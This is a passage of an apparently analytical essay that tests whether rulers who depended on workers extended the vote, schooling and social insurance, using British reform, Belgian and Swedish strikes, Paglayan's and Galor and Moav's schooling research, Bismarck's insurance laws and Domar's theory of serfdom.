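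Britain in 1848 doesn't fit the pattern. Revolution had spread across the continent, and the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, gathered in London that April with an enormous petition. The government enrolled tens of thousands of special constables, Parliament rejected the petition, and the next reform came in 1867. Aidt and Jensen's version of the theory allows for this, because it expects an elite to use repression when repression is easy. As with coercion in the earlier decision rule, this explains a case only if we can judge how easy repression was without looking at the outcome.

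Aidt and Jensen found little sign that franchise reform followed industrialisation, as it should have if states had widened the vote because they needed industrial workers. But they did not design their study to test this, and included industrialisation only to rule out other explanations.

The reform of 1832 offers evidence on the fear of revolution within one country. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, English farm laborers burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. These Swing riots mostly fell between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot within that distance was associated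 with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of a constituency's seats that reformers won.

As a placebo test, Aidt and Franck checked whether the same riots "predicted" the results of the 1830 election, which came before nearly all of them, and found no significant link. The effect was larger when they estimated each area's exposure from its travelling distance to Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. By their main estimate, the 9.5 riots near the average constituency would add about 4.5 points to the reformers' share of seats. That share rose by 13.7 points, so the riots would account for about a third of the rise, although Aidt and Franck say about half.

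Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". His bill gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants, whom he expected to side with the existing order. The farm laborers who had rioted could not vote until the reform of 1884. Threshing machines were making these laborers less useful to farmers, but their riots frightened enough voters to help bring about the reform Grey introduced.

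Members of Parliament had motives besides fear of revolution when the House of Commons backed the Reform Bill by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) finds that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part in that vote. Some members also seem to have voted for the bill because their counties would gain seats.

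Przeworski used data on suffrage laws from around the world to test whether the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote. He concludes that poorer men won the vote by fighting for it, while political parties gave women the vote in the hope of winning elections. The size of a country's armed forces made no difference in his tests, which weakens the case for a link between mass armies and the vote. His measure of unrest combines strikes with riots, so it can't be used to tell whether governments feared a loss of labor or a loss of power. According to Aidt and Jensen, the test using this measure covers only the years after the First World War, when most European men could already vote.

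Evidence from Africa points more clearly to governments' fear of revolution. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to democratic reforms in both Africa and Europe. The African research links economic shocks to riots, and riots to democratic change. Economic shocks make people poorer and angrier without making them more useful to the government.

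### Politicians looking for voters

Ruth Berins Collier's *Paths Toward Democracy* (1999) compares how countries in Western Europe and South America became democracies, and finds that labor's role varied widely. In some countries, pressure from unions and workers' parties sped up the change. In others they played little part, and politicians already in office extended the vote to gain supporters or outmaneuver a rival.

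Britain's reform of 1867 is the usual example. The Conservatives, led in the Commons by Disraeli, helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, took office and then passed a more radical one. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that they did it to win votes, because the reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but by only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election, in 1868. That defeat doesn't settle what Disraeli intended, though, since a party can lose an election it hoped to win. In July 1866 a banned reform meeting had ended in riots in London's Hyde Park, and Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to write it themselves. Parliament may therefore have acted because of popular pressure, with party rivalry determining who got the vote.

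### General strikes for the vote

Belgium extended the vote in 1893, a year in which Aidt and Jensen list no revolution anywhere. Until then, only about 137,000 men could vote in a country of some six million people. When parliament rejected universal male suffrage that April, the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike, and around 200,000 people stopped work. Troops and civic guards shot and killed several strikers. Within a week parliament gave every man aged 25 or over a vote, with one or two extra votes for men who had property, educational qualifications or, in some cases, families. The governing Catholic party found this system acceptable, and won 104 of the 152 seats in 1894.

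A week's lost coal did the economy little harm, so the strike probably worked mainly because it raised the prospect of something worse. Later strikes won less, though they should have won more if lost output had moved the government. In 1902 some 300,000 Belgians struck for equal votes, troops again killed strikers, and parliament refused. In 1913 an even larger strike, which the party had spent months preparing and kept peaceful, won only a commission to study the question. Men gained equal suffrage in 1919, after the war and the revolutions in Russia and Germany.

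In Sweden, more than 100,000 workers struck for three days in May 1902 while parliament debated the franchise. Parliament asked for another inquiry. Five years later a Conservative government gave nearly all men the vote for one chamber, but kept control of the other through a system that gave richer taxpayers more votes. In 1909 about 300,000 workers struck for a month over wages and lost. The Conservatives gave up the weighted votes only at the end of 1918, when revolution had just brought down the German monarchy and Swedish workers were protesting in the streets. The political scientist Timothy Tilton wrote that democracy won in Sweden without a revolution, but "not without the threat of a revolution".

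There is little statistical evidence on strikes alone. Wonik Kim compared strikes with franchise reforms in 12 Western European countries from 1880 to the Second World War and found a link. Aidt and Jensen report that the link no longer holds after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit all of them in the same year.

### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell makes the strongest case that the ability to strike gave workers political power. By the late nineteenth century, he argues, industrial countries ran on coal from a few districts. Many men cut it underground, where managers could barely supervise them, and other workers moved it along a few railway lines to ports, factories and power stations. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore cut off a country's energy by stopping work at a few points. Mitchell thinks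 this power helped workers win the vote and the first welfare programmes.

Oil took much of that power away. Producing it requires fewer workers, who stay above ground in view of their managers. It moves through pipelines and pumping stations instead of along railways, and tankers can change course if a strike closes a port. Mitchell argues that American officials used Marshall Plan money to move Western Europe from coal to oil after 1945, partly to weaken the miners' unions.

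Workers who can shut down a vital industry have won better wages and working conditions more often than they have won the vote. Nearly a million British miners struck in 1912, and within weeks Parliament passed a minimum wage law for them. Most of them could probably vote already, under the reform of 1884. In 1905 about 200,000 miners struck in the Ruhr, and Prussia changed its mining law to limit some of the worst practices but kept its unequal voting system. South Africa's gold mines depended just as heavily on Black miners, but police broke their strike in 1946.

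Mitchell's argument works better for cases where a government finds a substitute for what strikers produce. Before the British miners' strike of 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, and during the strike the stations burned far more oil. The miners stayed out for a year without causing power cuts and went back to work with no agreement.

Oil workers can still find chokepoints, especially in a country that depends on oil exports. In autumn 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike, and by the end of December exports had stopped. The loss of revenue helped bring down the Shah, but the Islamic Republic that replaced him soon suppressed the councils the strikers had set up.

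## Mass schooling as investment in workers or training in obedience

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that even without the threat of a strike, a state may provide schools because educated people produce more or fight better. But governments may also have built schools because they feared their people and hoped to make the next generation more obedient.

### Why factory owners might pay for schools

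Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that industrialists came to support tax-funded schools out of self-interest. Machines produce more when skilled people run them, but poor families couldn't borrow to pay for an education. A single employer also had little reason to pay, because a trained worker could leave for a competitor. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who founded schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit". A tax avoids this problem because every owner contributes and any of them can hire the graduates.

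In the model, owners want schools only once the economy has enough machinery. Output is

A × K^α × H^(1 − α),

where K is physical capital, H is the total skill of the workforce, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income. Let γ be the skill that the first unit of school spending adds. That unit raises output by (1 − α) × A × (K/H)^α × γ, while a unit spent on machinery raises it by α × A × (K/H)^(α − 1). Schools are the better investment when

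K/H > α / ((1 − α) × γ).

With invented values of 12 for A, one-third for α and one-quarter for γ, the threshold is 2:

| Capital per unit of skill (K/H) | Gain from one more unit of machinery | Gain from the first unit of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |

Below the threshold, the model's economy has no public schools. Above it, workers and owners agree on the best school tax. Each group receives a fixed share of output, so both want the tax that makes output largest. Landowners who needed field hands had less to gain, and planters in the American South fought schooling for Black children.

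English history fits the model fairly well. In 1841 only about 5 percent of working men had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the state spent almost nothing on teaching the poor. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures, and a juror reported that his colleagues blamed Britain's lack of industrial education. W. E. Forster, the minister behind the Education Act of 1870, told the House of Commons that "upon the speedy provision of elementary education depends our industrial prosperity". The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870 and 74 percent in 1900.

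Another possible explanation is that the reform of 1867 had just given many urban workers the vote. Robert Lowe, who had opposed the reform, said that Parliament must now get "our future masters" to learn their letters. Galor and Moav reply that workers did not become the majority in all urban constituencies until 1884, but politicians could have wanted to educate new voters well before then.

Their statistical test uses a later law, the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members of Parliament from counties with more skilled employment were more likely to support it. The estimated link shrank by more than half after controlling for income, religion, region and party, and was then significant only at the 10 percent level. Party mattered far more, as Conservatives voted for the act by 155 to 3 and Liberals against it by 98 to 19, partly because it gave the Church of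 England a role in schools. The measure of skilled employment also includes banking, shops and the professions, so it doesn't isolate the interests of manufacturers.

The United States is a harder case for the theory. Galor and Moav accept that American employers had little reason to pay for local schools, because pupils could move away for work. Yet 89 percent of white Americans could already read in 1870, and the country later built a huge system of public high schools. Local communities did much of this without needing industrialists to lead.

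### Schools for soldiers

States also had military reasons to teach children. Schools can produce recruits who read orders, share a language and feel loyal to their country. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, people commonly said that the Prussian schoolmaster had won the war. France lost a war with Prussia in 1871 and a decade later made primary schooling free and compulsory.

Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and military rivalry*, tested this explanation with 150 years of data from European countries and postwar data from a much larger group of countries. Countries that faced military threats invested more in education. Democracies invested less than other states but responded more strongly to threats. The pattern also held for rivalries in a country's neighborhood, which its government has less control over. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only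 because ambitious governments both started conflicts and opened schools.

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, agrees that wars between states help explain school reforms in nineteenth-century Europe, but points to several reforms they don't explain. France passed its first major primary school law in 1833, during peacetime. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, as the Seven Years' War ended, but Frederick II had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began. In Latin America, wars between states made up only about a quarter of all wars from 1810 to 1900.

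### Most schools came before democracy

Primary schooling was often widespread before countries became democracies, although many political scientists have credited democracy with its spread, reasoning that poor voters would demand it. Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, tested this explanation with enrolment data for 109 countries from 1820 to 2010. In countries that became democracies, about 70 percent of children already attended primary school just before the change. In 33 European and Latin American countries, the central government began to fund, run or regulate primary schools an average of 107 years before democracy arrived.

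Paglayan found that democratization had no statistically significant effect on primary school enrolment after allowing for the fact that enrolment was also rising in autocracies. The estimate was −2.4 percentage points, whereas a simple comparison of enrolment before and after countries became democratic gives an increase of about 30 points. Democracy did seem to expand primary schooling in the quarter of cases where most children had previously gone without it. It also increased secondary enrolment, especially after 1945.

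Autocrats must therefore have had their own reasons to build schools. The Soviet Union in the 1920s and 1930s and China in the 1950s built them partly because they wanted skilled workers for industry. However, enrolment figures can't show that a government wanted skills, because schooling and skills are only weakly related. Across countries, the correlation between average years of schooling and students' mathematics results is 0.07.

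### Teaching obedience after a revolt

Paglayan argues that many governments expanded schooling because they were afraid of their people. Reformers had long claimed that schools could teach poor children to respect authority and accept their place, but others in the elite objected to the cost. A violent revolt could change their minds by showing that people were more dangerous than they had thought and that troops might not always contain them. In UC San Diego's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, Paglayan describes the routines that reformers hoped would make good behavior a habit, such as marching in silence from the classroom to the break room.

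Her data cover 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015, and she could study enrolment before and after a civil war in 23 of them. Twelve of these were undemocratic before, during and after the war, and their average enrolment rose from 20 percent before the war to 32 percent twenty years after it. She estimates that the war added 11.2 percentage points, compared with countries that had not had a civil war. Enrolment in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and banking crises had no comparable effect. Still, 12 wars are few, and other changes in the same decades could have affected the two groups differently. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children to school, not only on how many schools the state builds.

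Chile offers more direct evidence of the motive. In 1859 radical leaders in the mining province of Atacama started a revolt, and at first the rebels outnumbered government troops four to one. Congress had failed to pass national school bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860, the year after the government defeated them. Primary enrolment rose from 12.3 to 19 percent over the following decade. The government expanded schooling most in Atacama, and Paglayan estimates that the province would otherwise have had 26 percent fewer primary schools.

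The details fit a desire for obedience better than the other explanations. The neighbouring province of Coquimbo also depended on mining, but the government had easily put down the revolt there and built far fewer new schools, so the needs of the mines don't explain the difference. The new schools taught Catholic doctrine, which makes little sense as a concession to rebels who had wanted the Church out of state affairs. Before the war, President Manuel Montt had told Congress that he was satisfied with the growth of primary schooling. A month after it ended, he blamed the revolt partly on "the evil passions and ignorance of the masses" and asked for a national school law. However, the comparison between provinces depends heavily on Atacama, because the other rebel provinces gained few extra schools.

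Both sides of this debate cite some of the same evidence. Frederick II of Prussia worried that country children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become secretaries. Paglayan quotes him to show that he wanted contented villagers, while Galor and Moav quote him to show that rulers knew education was more useful in urban work. Galor and Moav also link the growth of French schools in the 1830s to industry's demand for skills. Paglayan links it to the riots of 1830 to 1832, and François Guizot, then education minister, supports that reading. He wrote that teaching children to respect the sovereign and the laws provided "a guarantee of rest and order".

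Both explanations can be right, but about different periods. Galor and Moav accept that religion, social control and military efficiency drove early public schooling, and argue that industry's needs became the main driver in the later nineteenth century. The United States may fit neither explanation. Education Next (2025), in a review of Paglayan's later book, asks whether American schools indoctrinated children or prepared them for life in a democracy.

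Kulveit and colleagues therefore chose a poor citation for their claim about schools. Paglayan mentions their version, and says industrialisation best explains schooling in cases such as the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s. But she is summarising other scholars' work there, and her own findings point to governments' fear of the population. The schools she describes are a public service, but governments built them to reduce the need for future concessions. Under the earlier decision rule, they were an investment in making coercion easier. She does not test whether the schools made people more obedient.

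### South Korea and Taiwan

Kulveit and colleagues cite no evidence that schooling and the rule of law helped make South Korea and Taiwan democratic. The need for skilled workers only partly explains why the two became democracies.

South Korea had nearly all its children in primary school by about 1960, before its export industries took off. Taiwan inherited a school system from its Japanese colonial rulers, and that system already reached about 70 percent of children in the 1940s. Taiwan's government extended compulsory schooling from six to nine years in 1968, when factories were expanding quickly, and this timing fits the economic explanation better. Both governments also used schools to teach anti-communism and loyalty to the state. From 1968, South Korean pupils had to memorise a national charter of education stating that they were born to revive the nation.

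If these governments wanted obedience, they did not get it. South Korean students led the protests that brought down President Syngman Rhee in 1960. In June 1987, mass protests by students and office workers in Seoul forced the government to accept direct presidential elections. In Taiwan, opposition politicians formed an illegal party in 1986. President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated it and ended martial law the next year, and voters first elected a president directly in 1996. Schooling probably helped people organise, but so did rising incomes. The United States was also pressing both governments to reform, and Seoul was about to host the 1988 Olympics.

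The rule of law is a less convincing cause, since Taiwan spent 38 years under martial law and South Korea's Park Chung Hee governed by emergency decree for much of the 1970s. North Korea also sent nearly all its children to school and remains a dictatorship. In *From Education to Democracy?* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared found that countries where schooling rose faster were no more likely to become democratic, though some later studies using other methods found a link.

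The government's need for workers gave it a reason to educate people. If that schooling did help them win the vote in 1987, it was because they used their education to press for rights the government had not wanted to give, not because the government needed them as workers.

### If workers' skills lose their value

In Galor and Moav's model, owners would stop supporting schools if machines took over enough work. If this raised capital's share of income from one-third to three-quarters, the threshold for investing in schools in the earlier example would rise from 2 to 12. An economy with 8 units of capital per unit of skill, which had gained a great deal from schooling, would then spend nothing on it. Workers and owners might also stop agreeing about taxes. Galor and Moav note that if capital can replace skills more easily than their formula assumes, the poor will want higher school taxes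 than the rich. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in skills to fall even before the machines arrive, because firms and individuals will see less point in training for work that machines may soon do.

If armies need fewer educated soldiers, the military explanation also predicts cuts to schooling, but governments might still want schools to teach patriotism. Paglayan found in survey data that people with more schooling were more willing to fight for their country in autocracies, but not in democracies.

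Fear of revolt would still give rulers a reason to keep schools open, and mass unemployment could strengthen that reason. Schools might then teach more loyalty and good behavior and less mathematics. Secondary schools and universities would be more vulnerable, because nineteenth-century governments that wanted obedience usually thought primary school was enough for the poor. A ruler who could prevent revolts more cheaply through surveillance or other means might not need even primary schools.

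In democracies, parents could still vote for schools that employers and generals no longer wanted. But they might care less about schools if education no longer helped their children earn a living.

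## Bismarck's social insurance and the loyalty of industrial workers

In the 1880s the German Empire, which Prussia dominated, became the first country to set up national insurance for workers against sickness, accidents and old age. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor behind the laws, was a conservative landowner who was also trying to crush the workers' party.

Men could already vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, under the rule Bismarck had introduced in 1867. The Reichstag could reject laws and budgets, so Bismarck needed its votes, but it could not dismiss him. The emperor chose the chancellor, and Horn and Kevins note in *Problem Pressure and Social Policy Innovation* that chancellors did not need parliament's confidence until October 1918.

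### Three laws for workers

| | Sickness (1883) | Accidents (1884) | Disability and old age (1889) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People insured | Industrial wage earners | Workers in mines, factories, shipyards and other dangerous workplaces; farm and forestry workers from 1886 | Nearly all wage earners, including farm workers and servants |
| Who paid | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Employers | Workers and employers equally, with 50 marks a year from the state for each pension |
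| Benefits | Doctor, medicine and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks | Treatment and up to two-thirds of wages from the 14th week; pensions for widows and orphans | A pension for people unable to work, and for workers aged 70 or over |

The details of sickness insurance come from *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019). The details of who paid for accident insurance and which trades it covered come from *Unfallversicherungsgesetz vom 6. Juli 1884*, a page on a German trade-union history site.

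The benefits were modest. Contemporaries complained that workers could hardly live on the sick pay. Workers also paid much of the cost of minor injuries through the sickness funds, which covered the first 13 weeks after an accident. An old-age pension was between 106 and 191 marks a year, when industrial workers earned about 700. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance*, qualifying took 30 years of work. People in their early twenties could expect to live to about 65, so a fair number reached the pension age of 70. The article's claim that few people lived long enough rests on an average life expectancy of 40, which is misleading because it includes the many children who died.

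The laws cost the central government very little. It contributed no money to the first two schemes and paid nothing towards pensions until 1891.

### Banning the workers' party

In May and June 1878 two men tried to kill Emperor Wilhelm I. Bismarck blamed the Social Democrats without clear evidence, and that October a newly elected Reichstag passed the Anti-Socialist Law. It banned societies, meetings and publications that promoted the overthrow of the existing order. Members of a banned society faced up to three months in prison, and anyone who gave it a room faced up to a year. In districts the government considered endangered, the police could also expel residents.

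Within a year of the Anti-Socialist Law of October 1878, the authorities had banned more than 200 associations, some of them singing clubs, and 400 publications. Parliament renewed the law four times. By the time it lapsed in September 1890, courts had sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison, according to *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*, from German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. But the law still allowed socialists to stand for the Reichstag as individuals and to speak there if elected.

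The government openly presented insurance as the other half of this policy. In November 1881 Bismarck read parliament a message from the emperor, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *Kaiser Wilhelm I's Royal Proclamation on Social Policy*. In it the emperor announced accident and sickness insurance, and said that repressing the Social Democrats was not enough and that the state also had to improve workers' welfare.

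In a speech of March 1884, published as *Bismarck's Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers' Compensation*, Bismarck called help for workers the "complement" to the Anti-Socialist Law. He argued that it would be unjust to stop a large class from defending itself and then offer it nothing. He hoped the reforms would eventually make the law unnecessary, but parliament renewed it two months later.

### A healthier workforce

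One explanation for the insurance laws is that the state and employers needed healthy workers and recruits. Many firms had set up sickness funds long before 1883, partly to raise productivity and keep workers loyal. Large industrial companies mostly welcomed the new laws. Paster, in *Bismarck social reforms*, quotes Henry Axel Bueck, who ran their main association, praising the system as "a work of civilization of the highest order". Employers had practical reasons for this support, since compulsory insurance stopped competitors from saving money by leaving their workers uninsured, and accident insurance replaced lawsuits under a liability law of 1871.

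Horn and Kevins argue that the pressure on the state was severe enough to threaten its survival. The number of industrial workers was growing quickly, especially in dangerous work such as mining, and the existing patchwork of local funds was inadequate. They point out that parties and interest groups with little else in common agreed that some kind of social insurance was needed. But Britain, which had industrialised much earlier and also had many dangerous mines, did not introduce compulsory sickness insurance until 1911.

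Bismarck's own record is stronger evidence against this explanation. Ayaß (2002) shows in *Bismarck und der Arbeiterschutz* that Bismarck blocked almost every law that would have prevented injuries or shortened working hours. In July 1877 a factory inspector visited two paper mills Bismarck owned and found an uncovered circular saw, unguarded machinery and a risk of explosion in the gas plant. Bismarck wrote on the inspector's letter, "Where is danger ever ruled out?" He then opposed plans to expand factory inspection.

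When Bismarck left office in 1890, a boy of 14 could still legally work 60 hours a week in a factory. The Reichstag had voted by a large majority to restrict Sunday work, but the upper chamber, which represented the state governments, rejected the bill in 1888. Bismarck argued that such laws would cost workers wages they needed. If the government had been mainly concerned with workers' health, it would probably have tried to prevent injuries as well as paying for them.

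The need for soldiers explains even less. The army preferred rural recruits, whom it considered more loyal, but the 1883 law left out farm workers. Pensions started at 70, when people were too old to serve.

### Fear of socialism

There is much better evidence that Bismarck feared the socialists. In November 1884 he told the Reichstag that even the modest progress made in social reform would not exist "if there were no social democracy" and if many people were not afraid of it. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, quotes this speech and Bismarck's 1881 remark that he wanted to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". The *Otto von Bismarck* page on Mises Wiki, a libertarian site, quotes him as saying that a man with a pension to look forward to is "far more content and far easier to handle".

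In 1881 the socialists won only about 6 percent of the vote, so Bismarck was trying to stop a movement from growing rather than to buy off an imminent revolt. The uprising that frightened German conservatives most was the Paris Commune of 1871, when radicals briefly took over the city. But France had no compulsory national pension law for workers until 1910, so fear alone can't explain why Germany acted first.

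Insurance would also have been harder for a later government to withdraw than the payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which an elite can stop once the danger has passed. Workers who had paid contributions had a legal claim to their benefits.

### Tying workers to the new state

The empire was only ten years old in 1881, and many of its people felt closer to Bavaria, the Catholic Church or the labor movement than to the government in Berlin. In its explanation of its first accident bill, which Hicks quotes in *Bismarck on Welfare and Dependence on the State*, the government said that poor people should learn to see the state as "not only a necessary but also a beneficent institution". Bismarck wanted a central insurance office and a subsidy from the empire so that workers would be grateful to the empire for their insurance.

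Many liberals objected because they wanted to leave insurance to private companies. The Catholic Centre Party, which Bismarck had fought throughout the 1870s over the Church's influence, feared a stronger central government, as did politicians who defended the rights of the separate states. In 1881 the Reichstag removed the subsidy from the accident bill, and the government dropped the bill. The next year Bismarck proposed a state tobacco monopoly, which could have paid for pensions and given the empire an income of its own. The Reichstag rejected that too, by a large majority. The accident law passed at the third attempt, without a subsidy and with employers' associations running the scheme.

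Ayaß, citing the historian Karl Erich Born, reports that Bismarck also hoped such associations would in the long run replace the Reichstag as the main place for making laws. Bismarck said in the 1884 speech that he did not want absolute rule and that parliament should be able to block bad laws and wasteful spending, but he added, "rule, gentlemen, that it cannot do".

Fear best explains why Bismarck chose to insure industrial workers, and state-building explains why he first proposed such a centralised system. Employers' interests help explain why business resisted the bills less than one might expect. The government depended on industrial labour, but there is little sign that workers got the laws by threatening to withhold it.

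### More votes for the socialists

If Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists, he failed:

| Election | Socialist share of the vote | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 6.8% | 9 |
| 1877 | 9.1% | 12 |
| 1878 | 7.6% | 9 |
| 1881 | 6.1% | 12 |
| 1884 | 9.7% | 24 |
| 1887 | 10.1% | 11 |
| 1890 | 19.7% | 35 |
| 1912 | 34.8% | 110 |

In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party. They won few seats for their share of the vote because constituency boundaries favored the countryside and other parties often united against them in run-off elections.

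Kersting tested whether sickness insurance contributed to this rise, using election results from 229 Prussian constituencies between 1874 and 1890. About 35 percent of blue-collar workers already had sickness insurance through miners' guilds, factories or crafts, so the law changed less where such schemes were common. Kersting compared constituencies with more and less existing coverage, while allowing for the share of blue-collar workers in each. Simply comparing industrial towns with farming districts would be misleading, because blue-collar workers were both the people who got insurance and those most likely to vote socialist.

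Before the reform, the socialist vote followed similar trends in places where the law would later insure many new people and places where it would insure few. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of the population that gained insurance was associated with about 0.8 points more for the socialists. In 1884, the party gained about 2 points on average, and about 1.6 points more in a constituency whose share of newly insured people was one standard deviation higher. Because the method compares places with each other, it can't show how the party would have done without the reform, so these figures don't mean that the reform caused four-fifths of the party's growth.

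Kersting thinks the socialists kept the credit for social reform because they had demanded it first. They quoted Bismarck's admission in their campaigns, and their members of parliament became more willing to work for gradual change. The effect was no larger where people subscribed to the party's illegal radical newspaper, which suggests revolutionary agitation was not the cause.

Resentment of the contributions is another possible explanation. The 1884 election took place in October, before the insurance began in December, so voters had not yet received any benefits, but many knew they would soon have to pay contributions. In Kananga, people became more politically active after collectors registered them for a tax, and German workers may have reacted similarly.

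Repression did not clearly work either. Kersting found no loss of socialist votes, and perhaps a gain, in the 30 constituencies where the government had banned at least one organisation. Other results vary with the kind of repression. Leonie Bielefeld found that censorship helped the party, while Henry Thomson found that expelling its leaders from cities reduced its vote.

The insurance system also gave the labor movement a base. In 1885 about 800,000 workers, almost a fifth of those insured, belonged to mutual funds that workers ran themselves. The Social Democrats had held more than 1,000 events to promote these funds. Members paid the whole contribution, and Bauernschuster and colleagues note that employers preferred to hire them because they then didn't have to pay the employer's share. In most of the compulsory local funds, workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and chose two-thirds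 of the representatives. By the early 1900s, Social Democrats ran many of the larger local funds. Workers' contributions thus gave them a say over sickness insurance, though not over the government.

Some historians argue that insurance made workers more loyal in the long run, citing the Social Democrats' vote in 1914 to fund the war. By then the party had become more moderate, but it also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia. Four years later, workers and soldiers helped overthrow the monarchy, even though their insurance was still in place.

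For more than three decades, Germany's rulers provided new services without giving parliament control of the government. Gulf monarchies later did something similar with oil money. But Germany is only a partial guide to what autocrats do, because its workers could vote. Bismarck might have cared less about their opinions if they had not been able to elect his opponents to the Reichstag.

### Fewer deaths among workers

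The insurance did more for workers' health than for their loyalty. Bauernschuster and colleagues compared death rates among blue-collar workers and their families with those of public servants in Prussia's 36 districts from 1877 to 1900. Like blue-collar workers, public servants tended to live in towns, but their access to health care did not change in 1884. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends until then. By the end of the century, insurance had lowered blue-collar mortality by 6.2 to 11.4 percent, roughly a quarter to almost half of the group's total decline.

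Healthier people may have moved into industrial jobs after 1884, which would distort this comparison. The researchers therefore also compared counties by how many blue-collar workers they had before the reform. By this estimate, insurance prevented 0.83 deaths per 1,000 people a year in the average county, about a sixth of the total decline in the death rate up to 1904.

Doctors at the time had no antibiotics and few effective drugs, so better treatment can't explain much of the fall in mortality. Deaths from tuberculosis and other infectious diseases fell most. Deaths also fell more where funds spent more on doctors, but not where they spent more on sick pay. Bauernschuster and colleagues think doctors taught working-class families about hygiene and how infections spread. Neither Bismarck nor the employers could have counted on this result, so it is weak evidence of why they supported the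 laws.

### Other governments copy the system

Austria was the first country to follow Germany, with accident insurance in 1887 and sickness insurance in 1888. Like Bismarck, its conservative government was suppressing socialists, but it had already limited the factory day to 11 hours, which he refused to do.

Britain introduced social insurance for different reasons. David Lloyd George, then finance minister, visited Germany in 1908 to study its system, and in 1911 Parliament introduced sickness insurance for most workers and unemployment insurance for some trades. The Liberal government was competing with the new Labour Party for working-class votes. Many politicians also worried about the nation's health because the army had rejected large numbers of unfit volunteers during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. The need for healthy soldiers and workers therefore explains Britain's reforms better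 than Germany's.

Russia came closest to Bismarck's combination of benefits and repression. In April 1912 troops shot dead well over 100 striking gold miners on the Lena river in Siberia, and strikes spread across the country. That June the tsar approved sickness and accident insurance for factory workers, which his ministers had been preparing for years. Workers elected representatives to the new sickness funds. The Bolsheviks used these elections to organise, and the tsar was overthrown less than five years after he approved the insurance.

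## Racial labor regimes and other cases where need led to coercion

Workers who are hard to replace can demand more, but their employers also have more reason to stop them from leaving. Under Russian serfdom, American slavery and South African apartheid, a ruling group forced people to work because it needed their labor. Unlike German workers under Bismarck, most of these people could not vote or change employers.

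### Why scarce workers can end up free or bound

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can exist together, but not all three. If land is plentiful and peasants may move, a landowner has to pay a hired man as much as the man could earn on his own farm, which leaves nothing for the owner. A government that wants to support a landowning class must then stop the peasants from moving.

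Russia was Domar's main example. Between 1492 and 1595 Moscow spent 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it also fought the Crimean Tatars. It couldn't pay enough soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates and expected peasants to work the land for them. But from 1552 Moscow's conquests along the Volga opened up better land, and many peasants left for it. Great lords lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers pressed for limits on movement. The state needed both soldiers and peasants, and it kept the soldiers by taking away the peasants' right to leave. By the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs.

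Domar also worked out when an owner would profit from using free workers instead. Suppose a free worker produces Pf and earns a wage of Wf, while a slave produces Ps and costs Ws to keep. The owner gains from free labor only if

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a free worker produces 100 and earns 70, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. Freeing the slave would add 20 to output but 40 to costs, so the owner keeps slaves. If the population grows until free workers will accept 35, freeing the slave adds only 5 to costs, and the owner prefers free workers. Domar concluded that bound workers in a crowded country become free "provided they stay poor". They gain personal freedom because employers can easily replace them, which is the opposite of what the dependence thesis predicts.

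The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people after 1347, making workers scarce. According to Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), wages rose at first but stayed higher only in parts of Europe, and the plague contributed to the end of serfdom in the west. In much of eastern Europe, however, landlords later bound peasants who had been free. Domar admitted that his theory could not explain why serfdom did not return in England when workers became scarce.

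Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer in the model can pay for "guns", which stand for anything from armed guards to friendly courts, to make it more painful for a worker to refuse the job. The employer uses more coercion when there is a larger gap between what the worker could produce and what the worker could get elsewhere:

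P × x − u.

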